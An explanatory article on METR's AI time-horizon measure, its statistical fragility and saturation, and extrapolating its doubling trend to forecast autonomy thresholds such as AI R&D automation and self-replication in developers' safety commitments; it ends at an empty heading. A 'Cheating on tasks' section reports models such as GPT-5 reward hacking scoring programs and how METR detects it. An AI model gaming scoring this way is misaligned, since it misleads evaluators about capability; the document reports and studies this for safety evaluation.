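# Extrapolating AI task horizons as an early warning of autonomy thresholds

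## What a time horizon measures and what an autonomy threshold is

A time horizon measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, based on the time a skilled person would need for it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has published horizons for new models ever since. Time horizons have grown exponentially. The best model of 2019 could complete tasks that would take a person about two seconds, and by early 2026 the best model's horizon was about 12 hours, according to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

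An autonomy threshold is a level of independent AI capability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards or a halt. Because those safeguards take time to build, evaluators and companies have extrapolated the horizon trend to try to predict when models will reach such a threshold.

### Human time as a ruler

METR tests agents, each made up of an AI model and a scaffold, the control program that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task over many steps. For the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They paid skilled professionals, known as baseliners, to make timed attempts at most of the tasks. The average time of the successful attempts at a task became its human time.

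| Human time | What the task asks for |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a Python script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that replays stock trades run 30 times faster by writing CUDA kernels, low-level code for graphics chips |

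Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest task that could be a paid project on its own takes around one hour. The easiest meaningful step of a real project, such as configuring a common software package, takes ten minutes.

Each agent then attempts each task several times. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, so a curve of success probability against human time slopes downward. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the 2025 study, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes.

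Kwa and colleagues measured task length in human time because they wanted a single scale on which to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. Ordinary benchmarks cannot provide one, because the best models soon solve nearly everything in them. The measure might also help explain why, in early 2025, models beat experts on most exam-style problems but could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a plain-language summary of the study, suggests that agents have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the knowledge or skill that any single step requires. If that is right, task length captures much of what holds agents back.

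### From t-AGI to the time horizon

The idea of ranking AI systems by task length predates METR's study. Kwa and colleagues credit it to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who proposed it in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). Ngo wanted to stop treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as all-or-nothing. He defined a "t-AGI" as a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t per task. A 1-second AGI answers trivia questions and recognises objects in pictures. A 1-hour AGI sits exams and diagnoses patients, and a 1-month AGI founds a startup or makes new scientific discoveries. Ngo stopped the scale at one year because people can almost always break longer projects into pieces. He judged the systems of 2023 to be 1-second AGIs and close to 1-minute ones.

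Ngo expected time to matter for several reasons. Staying coherent over a long stretch is hard even for people, and the longer a language model works, the further it strays from anything in its training data. Training a model on long tasks also takes more computing power, a point he took from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on biological anchors, which Epoch AI describes as an attempt to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Kwa and colleagues list that report as a forerunner, along with Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on how much computing power it takes to match the human brain. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra with introducing "time horizons" but adds that her central forecast of AGI in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

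The discussion under Ngo's post contains what may be the first extrapolation of the kind METR later made. A reader asked when AI would act coherently over several days. Ngo estimated six or seven years, assuming t grows tenfold every year and a half, and called his answer "very haphazard". That growth rate means t doubles about every five and a half months, not far from the seven months that METR measured two years later.

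It also contains an objection that people still raise. One commenter had spent a month or two working out how to think about a new kind of lidar, a laser ranging device, and doubted that language models would ever do such work. Summarising a ten-thousand-page book also takes a person a month, but he expected AI to manage it soon. On this view, the kind of work matters much more than how long it takes. Ngo granted that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than one would otherwise guess. How close together is an empirical question. If tasks that take humans the same time differ wildly in difficulty for AI, a horizon measured on software is poor evidence about anything else.

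METR's time horizon is a much weaker standard than Ngo's t-AGI. A t-AGI must beat most experts on most cognitive tasks, while an agent with a time horizon of t only has to succeed about half the time on tasks of that length in METR's own collection. Kwa and colleagues say in a footnote that their forecasts are for a one-month horizon on software tasks rather than a 1-month AGI, though they suspect a system with that horizon would be fairly capable in general.

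### What a ten-hour horizon does not mean

By January 2026, misreadings of time horizons were common enough that one of the main researchers behind the 2025 paper tried to correct them in a note, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026).

A ten-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish several times faster than people do, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The ten hours also have to form one piece of work. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

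A ten-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can do any ten-hour job. Even within METR's collection, the 50% success rate is an average across tasks on which the agent performs very differently. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons can be much shorter outside the collection. METR's note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, where models perceive poorly, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On some sets of tasks, the approach may not work at all. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance software job, which ought to track the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success on it, and the note's author says they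 don't know why.

The agent does not replace a worker. METR's baseliners start each task without prior context, so the right comparison is a new hire or a freelancer with ten hours to spend. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time for the same work. Most jobs also involve other people and have goals that no program can score. Nor can every task shorter than the horizon be handed over, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

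The estimates are also rough. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and the note's author says they have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The author does defend the trend's slope. Across horizons from seconds to hours, the horizon doubled every six to seven months over the long run, and errors in any one model's figure barely change that rate. This defence is fair and relevant to forecasting, which depends more on the slope than on any single estimate.

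But the second limitation in the note is harder to set aside. Most projects that take people months require collaboration, and METR's tasks include no back-and-forth with a human. So there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or with the usual feedback from a manager. The measure becomes vague at the long horizons where people have looked for the danger.

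### Thresholds and if-then commitments

Since September 2023, AI developers have published safety policies based on conditional promises, which Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach, calls if-then commitments in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). If a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay release or further development until certain protections are in place. Karnofsky calls the triggering capability a tripwire, and later that year he proposed six in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). The primer's worked example is a model that could coach a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to ensure that users cannot extract such help and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect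 the capability next year and people who expect it never to arrive can accept the same commitment. The second group thinks it will require little more than some testing.

Autonomy thresholds are tripwires for what a model can do by itself, rather than how much it helps a person. There are two main kinds. One is AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The other is self-replication, in which a model copies itself across servers, manages its own deployment and earns the money to keep running. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies and found that automated AI research was among the three most common concerns, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. Fewer companies covered replication.

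People fear that automated research would improve AI capabilities faster than anyone could arrange oversight. A company that crosses this threshold unprepared would also have less time to prepare for all the other thresholds.

Companies mostly define these thresholds by comparison with staff or the pace of research, and seldom in hours. Microsoft came closest to using a time horizon, with a level that includes tasks amounting to "multiple days' worth of generalist human labor". The policies also vary in firmness. Eight of the twelve included conditions for halting development, but the policies began as voluntary measures and companies can rewrite them. Anthropic revised its own in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raised the concern that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken theirs.

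### Forecasts, tests and gates

A developer that promises to have protections ready must start building them before the model needs them. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as reporting that its security, red-teaming and other teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time for its next level of safeguards. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, likewise stresses that safety policies should give companies a roadmap, so that security keeps pace with capability. A roadmap needs dates, and in Karnofsky's version, a company that expects tripwire capabilities in N years works backwards from N to decide how many people to hire and how fast to tighten its security.

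Testing a model does not supply N, because the model must already exist and the test itself takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a horizon. Most tests of dangerous capabilities are also easier than the dangerous tasks themselves, so a model that fails one is probably far from the tripwire, but a model that passes may or may not be close. Developers can allow for this with what Karnofsky calls a buffer, acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. Even then, they learn this from a model they have already trained. Some indicators come later still. One of OpenAI's markers for AI self-improvement is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace that could last for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and a model would already have crossed the threshold by the time anyone could observe it.

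A forecast covers models that nobody has built yet, so it can give years of notice, but it assumes that the trend will continue and that some particular horizon marks the threshold. Kwa and colleagues picked one month, or 167 working hours. They did so partly because of Ngo's list of what a 1-month AGI could do, and partly because new employees start to become useful after about a month, so an agent with that horizon might also be able to absorb the background of a project. These are sensible reasons for calling a one-month horizon important, but they do not show that such an agent could run a research programme or survive on rented servers. Kwa and colleagues claim only that they cannot rule out catastrophic harm.

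The connection is closer for AI research than for replication because, as foxphilip points out, a major part of AI research is software engineering. But the rest takes judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on how a developer uses it. A rough date is good enough for planning, since a company that hires security engineers a year too early wastes only some money. A gate is a rule that makes training, internal use or release depend on a measurement or forecast. It requires more accuracy, because a wrong forecast would either hold back a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. The question is whether the horizon trend is reliable enough to use in a gate.

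## How a model's time horizon is estimated, and where the estimate runs out

A gate would have to be based on the measured horizon of one model, usually the newest. METR calculates that horizon by fitting a curve to roughly a thousand passes and failures. The results constrain the curve well only if the suite contains many tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 the best models failed few of the tasks.

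### From tasks to passes and failures

Most of the 170 tasks in the original suite, TH1, came from two existing collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours. Kwa and colleagues added 66 new tasks, each a single step of software work lasting one to 30 seconds, so that the suite could also measure weaker models from before 2023.

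Baseliners made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They succeeded in only about half of their attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive than an ordinary average to one very slow attempt. For 21 of the TH1 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.

To test a new model, METR first tries it on a small development set, chooses a scaffold that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to ability. The agent then attempts every task in the main suite several times, starting afresh each time, with limits on time and on how much text it can process. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR now makes six. In theory the runs take about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and METR has to restart some runs.

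A program scores every run, and the method requires each score to be a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For other HCAST tasks, the agent passes if it reaches the target score that the baseliners were aiming for. For RE-Bench, it must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that falls just short of the human score therefore gets the same result as one that produced nothing.

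### Fitting the success curve

METR then models the probability p that an agent succeeds at a task with human time t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues adapted this formula from item response theory, which psychologists use to infer both the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from right and wrong answers. METR assumes that human time measures a task's difficulty, instead of inferring it from the answers.

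An invented example shows how the fit works. Suppose an agent attempts four unrelated tasks eight times each.

| Human time | Successes in 8 runs | Success probability on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 | 87% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 35% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 13% |

The best-fitting curve has the values of h and β that make these results most probable. Here h, the agent's 50% horizon, is two hours, even though the agent never attempted a two-hour task. The curve crosses 80% at about 26 minutes. β is about 0.62, using logarithms to base 2, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.9. This value of β is realistic, since METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average of roughly 0.6 for the original suite.

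If the four-hour task were replaced with another four-hour task that the agent completed in all eight runs, the estimated horizon would rise to six and a half hours. A single task rarely matters this much in a real suite, which has many more tasks, but success rates on tasks of the same length do vary this widely, as GPT-5's mixed record on two-hour tasks showed.

METR estimates the uncertainty in a model's horizon with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random variations of the data. Similar tasks form a family, and TH1.1 has about 80 families of between one and 20 tasks. For each repetition, METR draws families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task. It then refits the curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times when they estimated the trend. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the results. To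 stop large families from dominating the fit, METR also weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

All models face the same tasks, so an easy set of tasks raises all their horizons together. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the growth rate more than any single horizon. The bootstrap treats each human completion time as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the intervals widen by 14% when they include the uncertainty in those times.

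### Cheating on tasks

Some passes are false because agents sometimes reward hack, meaning they get a high score without doing the task as its designers intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR also prevents some cheating through task design. When it revised its suite in January 2026, one reason it changed or dropped tasks was that agents could easily cheat on them.

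In the example above, if the model had cheated in its only success on the 16-hour task, counting that run as a failure would cut the horizon from two hours to about one hour and 40 minutes, although only one run in 32 would change. A frontier model's horizon depends heavily on its results on a few long tasks, so undetected cheating on them could inflate it considerably.

### How the estimates moved with TH1.1

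The revised suite, TH1.1, has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and changed the definition or human time of 53 others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. METR then estimated new time horizons for 14 models, including these six.

| Model | Change from TH1 to TH1.1 | TH1 horizon in minutes (95% interval) | TH1.1 horizon in minutes (95% interval) |
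|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4 | +18% | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7% | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |

When METR used a different set of tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by more than an hour and its estimate for the later version of GPT-4 fell by more than half, though neither model had changed.

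METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals, although the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 falls just below its interval. This is a lenient test, because the old intervals describe how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1.

METR also changed the software that runs the tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effects of the new software and the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, probably because its scaffold and prompts elicited slightly more of their ability. On the new suite, the three models tested with both programs had almost the same horizons with each. METR concludes that the software explains a fairly small share of the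 changes in horizon estimates, and that most come from the new tasks and from chance variation between runs.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it has no rigid rule for choosing them. The revision lowered the estimated horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones, which made recent growth look faster. It also made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

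### How much depends on the statistical model

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. The procedure had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry looked for other weak points in the estimates. He concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Because it could do most of the tasks in the suite, the data constrained its curve less than any other model's, and its estimate depended more on the choice of method.

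The estimate is sensitive to strong models' occasional failures on very easy tasks. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no chance, and the fitting procedure penalises each result by the logarithm of its probability. A failure given a one-in-a-thousand chance therefore adds about ten times the penalty of one given even odds. The best fit is then a shallower curve, which allows for more failures on short tasks but also predicts more successes on very long ones. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was strictly better.

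Barry then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. Some capped the success rate at 99.5% to allow for occasional slips on trivial tasks. Some used curves that approach 100% more slowly, and others followed the observed success rates without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, the resulting 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5, and most were shorter than METR's published figure. He also tested how well each method predicted an agent's results on task families left out of the fit. The most accurate was a logistic curve with the same slope for every agent, which suggests that estimating a separate slope per agent adds more noise than information.

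The choice of tasks made a larger difference. About 15% of the suite is public, and a developer could have trained on it, so Barry recalculated the horizons with only the private tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, or nearly five hours. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5. It passed every run of one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also good at other optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench. Barry suspects that the model's scores are genuine and that a few tasks have a large effect on its estimated horizon.

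| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

Barry is least certain about the adjustment for errors in human times. He added artificial errors to the times, saw how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated backwards to guess what it would be without errors. He can't rule out any effect from no change to a 60% reduction in the horizon.

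Reasonable alternatives generally leave the horizon within METR's 95% interval, as Barry emphasises. But the two adjustments in the last row are both defensible, and together they lower the estimate to the bottom of that interval. The published figure for Opus 4.6 is more likely to be too high than too low.

### Equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, so making a task ten times longer should add the same difficulty whether it originally took three minutes or three hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and the results of 26 models.

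Nguyen and Fithian compared two new statistical models with the shared-slope logistic curve that had done best in Barry's tests. Their first model replaces log t, where t is the time a task takes a human, with a function f(log t), so the log-odds of success become α − βf(log t). Here α is the agent's ability and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The function is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. It can bend but never slope downwards, and it has the same shape for every agent. METR had tried splines before without success. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline to each agent.

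Nguyen and Fithian's second model is a full item response model, in which every task has its own difficulty. Human time predicts that difficulty through f, but a task or a whole family of tasks can be harder or easier than others of the same length. An agent's horizon is the task length at which its chance of success, averaged over the difficulties a task of that length might have, is 50%.

The second model also accounts for the tendency of an agent's repeated runs on the same task to end the same way. If runs were independent, the logistic model would predict that an agent passes all or fails all of its runs on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure is 83%. Running the same agent on the same task six or eight times therefore adds much less information than testing it on new tasks would.

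Nguyen and Fithian found that f is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, a 25-minute task is barely harder for AI than a three-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though the two gains look equal on METR's chart.

To check that the new models weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted them to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Both models beat the logistic curve on all 12 measures of prediction quality. Most of the improvement came from agents with horizons between two and 15 minutes, the generation of GPT-4. For most individual agents the difference could be due to chance, and for the strongest ones all three methods give nearly the same curve. The flat stretch therefore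 changes the trend's earlier points more than its latest ones.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. To their surprise, they found that the ability scores α from their second model, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability at software tasks even where the task lengths are wrong. That would be enough to rank models, but a threshold expressed in hours also requires accurate task lengths.

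TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and nobody knows the shape of f beyond that length. If f is flat there, a small improvement in ability could raise a model's horizon from two days to two weeks. If it is steep, horizons could stall while ability continues to improve. The one-month horizon that Kwa and colleagues chose as a milestone is more than five times as long as the longest task in TH1.1. Extending METR's straight line to that point assumes that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate, and a good fit on shorter tasks is weak evidence that it will.

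### Saturation

An agent that passed every run of every task would have no measurable horizon, because a longer horizon would always make its results more probable. Agents that pass nearly every run get an estimate, but it is unstable. In some bootstrap samples, the agent can do nearly all the long tasks drawn, and the estimated horizon rises sharply.

Cotra (2026), who had joined METR by the time she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The upper end of the interval is more than twice the length of any task it attempted.

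The intervals have widened with each of the strongest models. On TH1.1, the upper end is about three times the lower end for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about four times for Opus 4.5, and about 12 times for Opus 4.6. METR released TH1.1 partly to make its estimates for strong models more precise, but the suite was nearly saturated within two months.

On May 8, 2026, METR published a time horizon for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as the last point on METR's chart. METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a horizon. Saturation of the suite may not be the only reason, since METR also cites its limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations used to assess the risks of autonomous AI. Without these horizons, the chart gave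 outsiders no new information about the frontier for several months.

Adding longer tasks would help, but Cotra doubted that her colleagues could make enough of them to keep up through the end of 2026. She also questioned whether very long tasks measure the same thing as shorter ones. One person has to debug a failing test, because each step depends on the one before. A month of software work is easier to divide, and a team might finish it sooner by building several parts at once. A project of several years nearly always consists of smaller projects.

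If long projects were only collections of shorter tasks, agents with an 80-hour horizon might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing six months of work into pieces that don't require that understanding might take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. That would be a different quantity, so it could not simply be added to the existing trend.

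METR replaced the saturated suite in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that the new one, TH2, includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original. Horizons measured on TH2 are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Even the move to TH1.1, which kept most of the old tasks, raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%.

Saturation is a particular problem for a gate that permits release below a certain horizon, because passing it requires a reliable upper bound on the model's true horizon. Saturation affects the lower bound much less, since that depends mainly on tasks the model has completed. In early 2026, METR could be fairly confident that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of more than five hours on these tasks, but it could not show that the horizon was under 60 hours. If horizons double roughly every four months, as METR estimates they have since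 2023, that gap represents more than a year of progress. A company planning its security hiring can extrapolate from the more precise horizons of older models, but a company deciding whether to release its newest model needs to know that model's own horizon.

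## How a doubling trend gives a warning date

A warning date is the date when the best models' horizon would reach the length chosen to mark a threshold, if it kept growing at its measured rate. To calculate it, a forecaster needs the current horizon, the doubling time and the threshold.

### Fitting the trend

Kwa and colleagues plotted the 50% horizon of each frontier model against the date on which its developer first announced it. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by ordinary least squares, which chooses the line with the smallest total squared error:

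log₂(horizon) = a + b × (release date)

If b is in doublings per day, the doubling time is 1/b days. The estimated doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, horizons grow about 3.4-fold a year.

The line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is an empirical pattern, not a product of the method. The growth could stop or follow a different curve.

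### The warning-date rule

If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D months, then after t months it will be H₀ × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to the threshold horizon H* and solving for t gives

months of warning = D × log₂(H* / H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go, and D is how long each one takes.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. A working month of 167 hours is 6.2 times as long, or 2.63 doublings. At 3.6 months each, those take about 9.5 months, so the warning date is in early September 2027. If each doubling takes seven months instead, the warning is about 18 months and the date is around the start of June 2028.

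Other thresholds give very different dates. At the faster rate, the task horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in two months and a 2,000-hour working year in 22 months. A developer can't use the rule to determine which of these horizons, if any, is dangerous.

The next table applies the rule to the doubling times that METR has published, always going from 27 hours to 167.

| Models and suite | Doubling time | Months of warning |
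|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, TH1 (2025 paper) | 207 days | 17.9 |
| 2019–2025, TH1.1 with TH1 figures for the oldest models | 196 days | 16.9 |
| Since 2023, TH1 | 165 days | 14.3 |
| Since 2023, TH1.1 | 131 days | 11.3 |
| Since 2024, TH1 | 109 days | 9.4 |
| Since 2024, TH1.1 | 89 days | 7.7 |
| November 2026 update, TH2 | about 3.6 months | 9.5 |

Most rows combine a doubling time from one suite with a present horizon from another. This can skew the warning date, because the doubling time can change with the suite. The change from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, from 165 days to 131. It would have stayed the same if the new suite had multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor.

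The choice of period matters even more. METR gives the 131-day figure a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to a warning of nine to 14 months, while the table's rows range from under eight months to almost 18.

Analysts can get quite different doubling times from short periods because those periods contain few models. For 2024 alone, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about three months in an exploratory analysis that left out their single-step tasks, but they thought there was too little data for a robust extrapolation. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives about 185 days, or six months, for 2024 and about 135 days for the first part of 2025.

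### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

The present horizon and the doubling time can both be wrong, and the two errors affect the date differently.

If the true present horizon is k times shorter than the measured one, this level error adds log₂(k) doublings to the distance. The date is then D × log₂(k) months later, however far away the threshold is. A measured horizon that is too high by a factor of two adds one doubling, and one that is too high by a factor of ten adds 3.3.

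A slope error is an error in D, the doubling time. It changes the length of every remaining doubling, so its effect is proportional to the number of doublings left. If the true doubling time is 20% longer than the estimate, the warning time is also 20% longer, which adds two months to a ten-month forecast and a year to a five-year one.

Kwa and colleagues illustrate the difference with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A one-month horizon was eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at the 218-day doubling time they used for this example. Halving o1's horizon would delay the date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by another 4.8 years. With the threshold that far away, it made sense for them to care mostly about the slope, which they could also measure better than the horizon.

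By November 2026, the threshold was much closer, at 2.63 doublings away. Doubling the 3.6-month doubling time would push the projected crossing date back by 9.5 months, while halving the present horizon would push it back by 3.6 months. At one doubling from the threshold, the two errors would shift the date by the same amount. The greater reliability of METR's slope compared with its levels therefore becomes less reassuring as the threshold approaches.

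ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would change a 9.5-month warning by less than a month. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings, and move the date by more than four months. Counting baseliners' failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47% and bring the date forward by one to two months.

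The slope still matters, because the true rate of progress can change even when the past rate is well measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), discusses METR's estimate that capabilities inside Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to three times). That estimate comes from a general index of capability rather than from time horizons. If horizons sped up in proportion, a year's warning at the old rate would shrink to about four to nine months.

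### When an error cancels

The rule depends only on the ratio of the threshold to the present horizon. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, the error cancels out as long as the threshold is also measured on METR's scale. For example, a developer could set its threshold at tasks that would take METR's baseliners 167 hours, and predict the date without knowing whether an average engineer would take 80 hours or 300.

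The error does not cancel if the threshold refers to real work, such as a month's work by a developer's own researchers. In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from one of METR's code repositories, and the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. If that ratio held for all of METR's tasks, a horizon of 27 hours in contractor time would be 1.5 to 5.4 hours for experienced staff. Reaching a month of staff time would then take 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings than reaching a month of contractor time, which would add eight to 15 months at the recent rate. The true correction is probably smaller, because METR designs its tasks to need little background knowledge and these issues needed a lot.

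In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a larger gap between extrapolated horizons and those in data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at the recent rate. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which estimates METR horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If so, no fixed correction would be enough, because the gap would grow over time.

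Defining the threshold on METR's scale also does not remove errors that depend on task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger baseliners may have attempted the harder tasks. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short relative to short tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. METR has not published the data needed to test this.

### The forecast of a one-month horizon

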